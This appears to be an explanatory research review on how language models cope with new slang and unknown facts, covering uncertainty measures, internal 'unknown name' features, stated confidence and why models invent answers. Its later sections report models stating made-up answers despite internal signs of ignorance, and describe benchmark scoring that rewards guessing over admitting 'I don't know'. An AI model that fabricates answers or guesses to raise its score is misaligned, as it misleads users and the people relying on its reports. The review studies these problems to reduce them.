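| Model | Words | Word alone | With an example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Each model was tested on about 50 words, so each word accounts for around two percentage points. The five-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 is therefore too small to rank them, but all three models gained far more from search than chance could explain. Most definitions that weren't fully right were partly right. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 23% were partly right, and only about 7% of the words got a wrong answer or none.

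Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly benefited from an example sentence, so it seems to be worse at working out a meaning than at finding one. Claude Sonnet 5 made 5.8 search queries for every five words, but Gemini made only 1.8, so Gemini probably did not look up every word. This may partly explain its lower score.

An example sentence can help a model define a word when search does not. Of the 46 words that were new to all three models, there were nine that no model could define even with search, but at least one model could define two of those nine from an example sentence. Very recent slang may not have an explanation online yet, and a search engine can also return an older meaning of the same word.

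A shop's chatbot may have no web access. If it can retrieve only the shop's own documents, it will find the returns policy but no explanation of "run it back". Even with web access, it has to detect that an expression needs looking up, which is easier with a newly coined word than with a phrase like "run it back", made of three common English words.

Lee and colleagues' results also support giving models more context, though they did not test search. They had the models write dictionary-style definitions and scored them out of 10 for meaning, fluency and factual accuracy. Providing an example sentence raised the average score from 5.9 to 7.2, and GPT-5.4's from 7.5 to 8.7. Without an example sentence, scores fell steadily for more recent words, and adding one made the drop smaller. These scores look much better than Kim and colleagues' percentages partly because a definition can earn points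 for being well written. The judge, a Gemini model, was also slightly more generous than the human expert who checked 250 of the definitions.

### Knowing the meaning but not the source

People often understand a new expression by working out what it came from. Models can often give the meaning even when they can't identify the origin, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with the Chinese expression for "okay". Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens with Chinese expressions that replace a phrase's characters with similar-sounding ones. They showed each model the expression in a sentence and asked for the original phrase. Kimi-K2.5 failed to restore 27.9% of the phrases whose meaning it had correctly described, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, failed on 54.1%.

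Like DeepSeek-V3.2, the models usually answered with a paraphrase. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use such expressions online without spelling out the original, so a model can learn what an expression means from the surrounding sentences without ever seeing it alongside the original.

Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in Korean. They asked models to name the source words of 396 blends and abbreviations, such as *danmato*, which combines the words for "sweet" and "tomato". The score, out of 100, drops when a model misses source words or adds wrong ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 50.0, and the average was 26.9. In a smaller comparison, linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on this task.

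Even a correct definition can help a model only slightly. Kim and colleagues asked models how a word had been formed, for instance by joining two words or shortening a phrase, first giving them the word alone and then adding its definition. For words from before the cutoff, the definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, because it corrected 12.0% of the answers but turned another 8.6% from right to wrong. For later words, the gain was 10.8 points. Kim and colleagues think a model tends to stick to its existing analysis of a familiar word. Some of the answers counted as wrong may not be mistakes, since human annotators also disagreed about where one type of word formation ends and another begins.

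A chatbot may not need to know where the name *danmato* came from to take a customer's order, as long as it has learned that the word means a sweet tomato. But if a model has learned an expression only as a whole, that won't help it understand others that people coin in the same way.

### English words and slang

The Korean and Chinese results do not show how well the same models would do in English. Most models are trained on more English than Korean or Chinese, which should help, and new English words are less likely to be built from single syllables of a phrase. Kim and colleagues tried their collection method on English and found 210 neologisms on Reddit and 160 in the news, but did not test any models on them.

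Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured how much a single new word affects translation. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and commercial translation services translate 100 English sentences, each containing a neologism, into Chinese. The systems translated 34 to 47% of the sentences correctly. When the researchers replaced each neologism with a common word that also made sense in the sentence, the systems got 67 to 73% right. They still did worse on sentences with neologisms from before 2020 than on those with common words, even though they had had more time to learn these older neologisms.

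Success on one task did not guarantee success on another. For 64 of the neologisms, GPT-4 chose the right word to fill a gap, gave a correct definition and recognised the reference definition as correct. But only 53% of its translations of sentences with these words were good.

One result in English seems to conflict with the Korean findings. Across the models Zheng and colleagues tested, completely new words were the hardest to predict, but the models defined and translated them better than new combinations of familiar parts. This is probably because most of the completely new words in the collection had become popular enough for people to write about them, whereas many of the combinations, which anyone can make, had hardly caught on. Familiar parts may therefore help most with words a model has not seen, as in the Korean test, and matter less once a word is common in its training text.

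Slang and new words only partly overlap. In *Toward Informal Language Processing*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the slang in subtitles from 100 American and British films, then asked models to find it. GPT-4 scored 84.4 out of 100 at telling whether a sentence contained slang, but only 64.1 at picking out the slang words. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 84.2 and 71.4 after further training on the subtitles.

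A model may be less likely to identify an expression as slang when it understands the expression well. In one subtitle, a character says that another got "pissed off". GPT-3 gave "pissed" a higher probability in that sentence than "angry", which suggests that it had learned the expression well, but it did not label the sentence as slang. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in a sample of 32 sentences, though it was weak for GPT-3. The models seemed to treat a word as slang partly because they had given it a low probability.

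This may explain why the models gave British slang lower probabilities than American slang, relative to ordinary words with the same meaning, even though most of them detected British slang more often. The probabilities come from only 59 American and 161 British sentences. In separate examples from a slang dictionary, the models were also less confident about contemporary slang than about older slang. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT models probably learn slang senses as rare meanings of words and have no special way of handling slang. If so, a model should handle slang senses that are common in its training text well and recent ones poorly, as with any other word.

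In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 make up slang and compared it with human slang from the Online Slang Dictionary. The dictionary has fairly similar numbers of newly coined words and old words with new senses, but the models coined new words far more often than they gave old words new senses. Their slang was also more often about cheerful subjects such as energy and excitement, while the human slang was more often about sex or used swear words.

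The experiment tested how models produce slang, and a model may well understand expressions it would never make up. But if these preferences reflect what a model expects slang to look like, it may overlook slang made of ordinary words, such as "cooked" and "run it back". GPT-5.1 had little trouble spotting new senses of Chinese words when it could compare four sentences, but a chatbot reading a customer's message has only one.

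## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A chatbot that cannot interpret "run it back" can ask the customer what she meant, but only if something measurable distinguishes her message from messages it can interpret. Researchers have looked for such signals in how unusual a message is and how uncertain the model is about its answer.

These signals do not always match. "hiya wot time u open 2moz xx" is unusual compared with most written English, but it is easy to answer if the shop's documents include its opening hours. The question about stock in Leeds uses ordinary wording, but a chatbot cannot answer it without the stock system.

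### Measuring how unusual a message is

The usual starting point is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the *T* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*)

Stranger text has a higher perplexity. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the text's perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

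Arora and colleagues applied this kind of measure to incoming text, and it easily separated business reviews from film reviews. Developers can also calculate the perplexity of the model's own reply, but this works much less well as a warning. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it other kinds of text. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had slightly lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, although the researchers had expected unfamiliar text to raise perplexity. The model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that is useless as a summary but probably easy to predict.

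Ren and colleagues got better results by measuring how far a text lies from the training examples. They averaged the vectors for a text's tokens in the model's last layer, which gave one vector *x* per text. From 10,000 training examples they calculated the average vector *μ* and a matrix *C*, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance is then

(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

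If each text were represented by a single number, this distance would be the squared number of standard deviations from the training examples' average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a text at 16 scores 9. If the training examples vary more and the standard deviation is 6, the same text scores only 1. Ren and colleagues also calculated the distance to a broad sample of web text and subtracted it from the distance to the training examples. A positive result means the text resembles general web text more than it resembles the training examples.

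The table shows how well each measure separated BBC articles from other texts, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity of the summary | Relative distance of the text | Relative distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 66.5 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| Stories from Reddit | 90.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
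| Casual chat conversations | 85.1 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Ren and colleagues also trained a model to translate English into French and tested it on text from other fields. Relative distance detected Reddit comments well, with a score of 94.3, but failed on legal texts, with a score of only 38.9. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the training data, a larger share than in any other test collection. The model also translated the legal texts well, so a warning would have been unnecessary. Its translations of the Koran, film subtitles and Reddit comments were the worst, and relative distance detected all three.

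Ren and colleagues use the term "selective generation" for a system that replies only when it predicts the reply will be good. They had people rate summaries from 1 to 5, then compared how the ratings and the perplexity scores ranked them. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256 for BBC articles but only 0.068 for chat conversations. Perplexity therefore gave little indication of quality for the chat conversations, where a warning would have been most useful.

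When Ren and colleagues pooled all the sources, perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.300 and the summary's relative distance had 0.385. Adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two measures raised the correlation to 0.415. They suggest that perplexity reflects ambiguity in the text, while distance reflects a lack of similar training examples. A system that withheld the worst-ranked summaries dropped those of Reddit stories and chat conversations first, and kept nearly all those of news articles until it was withholding more than 30% of the total.

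These were specialised models with a narrow, known set of training examples. A general chatbot's training text covers almost everything, so there is no compact group of examples to measure from. A shop with access to the model's vectors could instead compare new messages with earlier ones from its customers. That might flag "shoogly" but could easily miss "run it back", just as the distance measure missed the legal texts. In this case, though, the phrase would be difficult for the model despite its familiar words.

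### Asking the same question several times

Uncertainty about the answer is easier to measure, because a model that lacks the correct answer often gives a different one each time it is asked. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

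Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0.

Applied directly to a model's wording, this formula overstates the uncertainty. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as three outcomes, although they are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate semantic entropy, the entropy of the meanings:

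1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers per question in most of their tests.
2. Have another program check each pair of answers. If each one implies the other, they go into the same group.
3. Add up the probability of each group and apply the entropy formula to the groups.

If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace them. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

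Suppose the shop asks its model five times what "cooked" means in the headphones message. Two replies give "broken", two give "heated" and one gives "cancelled". The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.05 nats. Other sets of replies give the following results.

| Five replies about "cooked" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Five say broken | 0 |
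| Four say broken, one says heated | 0.50 |
| Two say broken, two say heated, one says cancelled | 1.05 |
| Five different meanings | 1.61 |
| Five say heated | 0 |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. A model that always reads "cooked" as "heated" scores 0, the same as a model that always reads it correctly. Semantic entropy detects arbitrary answers, but a model may consistently repeat a mistake it learned from its training text. Farquhar makes the same point in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) and adds that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic". Old words with new senses are likely to cause such consistent mistakes.

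But many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google queries and mathematical word problems. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy 79.0% of the time on average. Ordinary entropy identified the wrong answer 69.1% of the time, and asking the model how likely its answer was to be true did so 69.8% of the time.

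Another method did worse than semantic entropy because it depends on examples of right and wrong answers. It uses them to train a small program to predict errors from the model's vectors. The program scored 68.7 on average, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than its examples. Semantic entropy needs no such examples, so a change in what customers ask about should harm it less.

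The grouping step can also cause errors. One model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998. The grouping program treated these as different meanings, so the correct answer looked uncertain. Long replies need extra steps, because a model may mention different facts each time even when it is not uncertain about any of them. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. This method also detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

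The method might help a shop tell which of the two failures has occurred, although Farquhar and colleagues did not test it on slang. If the model's readings of "run it back" vary, the wording is the problem, and the chatbot should ask what the customer meant. If the readings agree but the model gives a different warranty period each time, it has understood her but lacks the facts. The method would take more time and computing, since every message needs several replies.

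### Features for known and unknown names

Before a model writes anything, its internal vectors may also contain a sign that it does not know the answer. Researchers look for this sign with a sparse autoencoder, a second program that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many of these directions, called features, are active for one recognisable kind of text.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

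The best features, in the middle layers, worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another, for unknown names, was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown", on "20 Angry Men" and on "Michael Joordan", a famous name with one extra letter. It was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 answered questions. If *x* is the vector for the last token of a name and *d* is the direction of a feature, the change is simply

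*x*_new = *x* + *αd*

where *α* sets the strength. When they raised the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost every one of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. With the same change, it also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the direction from the model entirely, it declined far less often. Raising the known-name feature had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise said it did not know.

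The features seem to work partly through attention. Some parts of the model collect facts from a name and carry them to the point where the reply begins. Raising the unknown-name feature made these parts attend less to the name, even when it was famous. Adding random features of the same strength did not produce the same effects, so the researchers probably had not merely disrupted the model. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

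Ferrando and colleagues found the features in Gemma 2 before fine-tuning, when it only continued text. The same features changed how often the fine-tuned version declined to answer, so fine-tuning probably used a distinction the model had already learned.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever the model replies to a user, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name weakened the "can't answer" features and the model wrote "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the features stayed active and the model apologised that it could find no such sports figure. When the model was continuing text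 instead of replying to a user, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball.

Anthropic's researchers also strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, and the model then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". Strengthening the unknown-name features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan, although a similar change had worked in Gemma 2. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

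This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any features being suppressed.

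A customer could trigger the same failure by asking whether a famous brand of headphones has a function the model knows nothing about. Slang may pose a similar problem, because a word like "cooked" is familiar even when its slang sense is not. But both research teams studied names and titles, so it is uncertain whether models have comparable features for unfamiliar meanings.

### Why recognition may not reach the reply

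Even when a model's vectors distinguish what it knows from what it does not, its reply may not reflect the difference. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, song or city. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the internal features that separate known from unknown names shifted this answer only slightly. The form of the question also affects the reply. Jung and Gonen got more invented answers when they asked what a made-up term meant than when they asked whether it existed.

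*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) measured this gap more directly. It tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on mathematics problems that were unsolvable because they lacked necessary information or contained contradictions. One was to find the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 − 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with no definition of the operation ⊗. The instructions told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved.

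On 284 problems with missing information, the models abstained only 16.9 to 54.2% of the time. Otherwise they made up the missing information and gave an answer, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. The weakest model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, invented an answer to 27.8% of the problems and never finished 55.3%. The models did better on simpler word problems, where they abstained 30.7 to 82.3% of the time.

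Liu and colleagues then trained a simple program to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the models' internal vectors. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most of the models. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have kept reasoning until it reached the limit, it wrote "I don't know" at one of these points. It could often also explain what was wrong with the problem.

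This evidence does not fully support the word "knowingly" in the title. A separate program can extract information from a model's vectors that the model never uses. The program may also have detected signs that the reasoning was going badly, such as repeated false starts, which can occur without the model recognising that the problem has no solution. The models' explanations are better evidence, but the researchers got them by asking why the problem was unanswerable, which gave away part of the answer.

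A further experiment showed that the signal can help models abstain. Whenever the program classified a problem as likely to be unsolvable, Liu and colleagues added an instruction not to make assumptions and to stop if information was missing. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 16.9 to 60.9%, and the strongest model's from 54.2 to 78.2%. Their accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively. Making the models stop early without the added instruction was less effective, and the weakest model then invented more answers than before.

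These models are small, and a missing condition in a mathematics problem is easier to define than a missing fact about a shop's stock. Still, the results suggest that a model can contain signs that it does not know an answer even when the chatbot fails to say so. Developers can also use fine-tuning to change how models treat these signs.

### Stated confidence

Most companies that use another firm's model cannot inspect its vectors. They can, however, ask it how confident it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average of

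(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% confident and wrong adds 0.81 for that question, while one that is 30% confident and wrong adds only 0.09. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875 on average, so a higher score is worse than honest guessing.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.367. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer. A shop that chooses a small model because it is cheap and fast may therefore get misleading confidence figures.

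The study emphasizes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That claim is weak for the top two models, whose scores are identical to three decimal places. In addition, the Brier score rewards both knowledge and calibration, since a model that is always right and always certain gets a perfect 0. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question.

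One type of question resembles the one about stock in Leeds. It asks for facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually gave their answers about a 25% chance of being right, so they recognised that they were guessing. They were right more often than that, so they were slightly too cautious. But the test required a probability for every answer, and a chatbot's customers rarely ask for one.

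Confidence figures can also be informative without being accurate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance for each one and then attempted the 87 problems that remained after an audit. Its estimates scored 71.4 at ranking the problems it would settle above those it would not, where 50 is again chance. This score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 30 points too high. A shop could use such a ranking to pass the least certain tenth of its messages to staff without trusting the percentages.

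## Inventing an answer

A model's internal vectors often contain signs that it lacks an answer, but it may still state one as fact. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined models just before the first word of the reply. In an average of 27% of cases, ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters favoured an opening that commits to an answer when the question had none. Researchers have traced this tendency to how models are trained and how developers score them.

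### What fine-tuning teaches a model about unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning a model only on correct answers can still teach it to make answers up. Suppose the electronics shop fine-tunes its model on old conversations in which employees read stock levels off a screen. The model is trained to reply "Yes, we have three black pairs in Leeds", but nothing in the question indicates that there are three. It can learn only the general form of such replies, a "yes" followed by a small number, and it may later reply that way about a shop that has sold out.

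Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea on Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that fine-tuning goes well when the model already associates the question with its answer. Where no such association exists, the model can still reduce its training error by making an "intelligent blind guess", the one set of probabilities that works best across all the unfamiliar examples:

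*P*_unf = the *P* that minimises Σ *L*(*P*, *sᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the target reply for unfamiliar example *i*, and *L* measures how badly the probabilities *P* fit that reply. The formula does not include the question, so the guess is the same whatever the user asks. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess as questions became less familiar.

The researchers first had to identify which questions were unfamiliar to the model. For trivia questions, they drew 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted how many were wrong. For multiple-choice exam questions, they measured how little probability the model gave to the right letter.

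Two models were then fine-tuned on the multiple-choice questions with different distributions of target answers. For the first, the target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, while half of the unfamiliar questions had the target answer B and the other half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

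The trivia experiment is closer to what a chatbot does. One model learned the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another learned to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model's training examples included "I don't know" just as often, but regardless of whether the question was familiar, and its replies did not depend on familiarity either. The training examples therefore have to pair "I don't know" with questions the model cannot answer.

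Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and receives a score for each. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but abstained when it lost none.

Developers often cannot check every reply, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to assign rewards. Reward models have the same weakness. When the unfamiliar answers in its training data were all correct, a reward model tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct, and when they were all wrong, it tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as wrong. Kang and colleagues found that overrating answers does more harm than underrating them. When they trained reward models to avoid overrating, the resulting chatbots wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

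Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, and the test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions. But the researchers changed only the replies or rewards attached to the examples, so those changes almost certainly caused the difference. A shop could apply the result by putting the stock record next to the employee's reply in each training example, so that the model learns to read the number from the record.

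### Errors that come from learning to predict text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) look for the cause earlier, in the training on large amounts of text. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

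Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not read a person's birthday cannot work it out. To show that such gaps lead to false statements, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging one:

1. Mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of randomly chosen errors.
2. Use the language model as a judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, count this as a verdict of "true".
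3. Let *m* be the share of verdicts that are wrong.

They then prove that the share of errors in the text the model itself writes, *e*, has a lower limit:

*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

|*V*| is the number of valid statements, so the second term is small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, is a measure of poor calibration. It compares how often the model's own text and the training text exceed the probability level in step 2. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions by simple rescaling. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of what the model writes will be wrong.

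For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they can estimate the error rate from the training text alone. The estimate uses an idea of Alan Turing's: if many facts in a sample occur exactly once, many others probably did not make it into the sample at all. Let *s* be the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, *W* the number of possible wrong answers to each question and *N* the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

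*e* ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Suppose 20% of the examples are birthdays that occur once. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. With a billion examples, the third term is also about 0.005, and the model should get at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong if *δ* is zero. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%. The minimum drops because the proof gives a weaker guarantee for smaller samples, and a model trained on less text might not make fewer errors.

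A finished chatbot still does not have to invent answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never invents anything if it looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their limits apply to a well-calibrated model before fine-tuning, when it has learned to imitate text in which people mostly state facts.

The argument also applies better to missing answers than to unfamiliar words. The length of a shop's warranty is as arbitrary as a birthday, but a reader can often work out a new word from its parts or the sentence around it, as the Korean tests showed.

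### Why guessing raises test scores

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most influential tests discourage developers from doing so. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine mark each reply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but judging by its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance may still earn less than a passable reply with invented details.

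A small calculation shows what such scoring rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than 0:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0

*p*(1 + *k*) > *k*

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

Without a penalty, *k* is 0 and so is the threshold. Then even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

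Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the remaining 400. The other guesses, getting 40 right and 360 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer only above this confidence | Careful model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 640 |
| 1 | 50% | 600 | 280 |
| 3 | 75% | 600 | −440 |
| 9 | 90% | 600 | −2,600 |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the guessing model wins. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gave more right answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones, would rise there too. If wrong answers were penalized, whether it rose would depend on the size of the penalty.

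Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty were hidden, no single model would do best at every level of caution. For a threshold of *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*). (Their preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They want developers to add this to the established tests instead of creating new tests for invented answers, because one new test would count for little beside a dozen that reward guessing.

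The same arithmetic applies to the rewards in Kang and colleagues' experiment. When a right answer scores 2 points, a wrong one −3 and abstaining 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if confidence is above 60%. When abstaining also scores −3, answering is better at any confidence above zero. The models behaved accordingly, abstaining on unfamiliar questions under the first scheme and guessing under the second.

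A shop could set its own threshold this way. If a false refund promise costs the shop nine times what a correct automatic answer saves, its chatbot should answer refund questions only when it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues agree that a penalty should ideally reflect the real harm, but think this is impractical for general tests because the harm varies with the user and the task.

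### How far this explanation goes

Vempala, a co-author of the paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The arithmetic of the grading rule is correct, but it shows only what would raise a model's score, not how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from the tests.

A test can change a model only if developers act on the results, for example by training the model on the test's scoring or releasing whichever version scores best. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) treats these as separate effects. It also notes that the argument that tests encourage guessing is stronger for multiple-choice questions. A model that knows nothing can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If it makes up the title of someone's dissertation, it will almost never be right, so it gains next to nothing by guessing, although it loses nothing either. Tests therefore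 give the least encouragement to elaborate inventions, which are the most common complaint. Kang and colleagues' result may explain those better, since a model can learn to produce plausible titles simply from training on many titles it had no way of knowing.

Kalai and colleagues also leave out misunderstandings. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, their framework counts a correct answer about mobile phones as right, because the question doesn't specify which kind the user meant. Similarly, a chatbot that is 95% sure the customer with the broken headphones means "give me a refund" by "run it back" will pass a 90% threshold and process the wrong request. Retrieval doesn't change the incentive either, since a model that finds nothing useful still loses no points by guessing.

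Early results for the proposed remedy in small models are poor. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of fine-tuning. Moon asked them short factual questions and stated a threshold in the instructions. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than a program that always abstains would have.

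Moon then added one line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". Abstention at the 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91% on average. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points without the line, and by only 0.8 points with it. Some versions made many decisions that no consistent rule could produce, such as declining a question at a threshold of 50% and answering it at 90%. In the worst case, such decisions affected 40% of the questions.

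Moon tested whether the models had failed because they lacked an estimate of how likely their answers were to be right. He showed them one of their own answers with its probability of being correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule strictly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models scored 0.037. They seem to have responded to the option of not answering and hardly at all to the probability.

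This is evidence against relying on a sentence in the instructions, but it doesn't show whether current tests cause guessing. Most of the models had no training with such thresholds. Moon trained one model on them. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had set in advance.

Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models estimate how likely their answers were to be correct, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer whose estimate fell below the threshold. With a 50% threshold, this worked better than instructing the models to answer or abstain. With a 75% threshold, it worked worse than the instruction when the questions used for the adjustment and the test came from different collections. A shop that wanted to filter replies this way would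 need a sample of its own customers' questions with checked answers.

### Made-up terms and names

Researchers usually need to know the correct answers before they can count invented ones. Jung and Gonen avoided this need in PhantomBench by asking models about things that do not exist. Any information a model gives about such a thing as if it were real counts as an invention.

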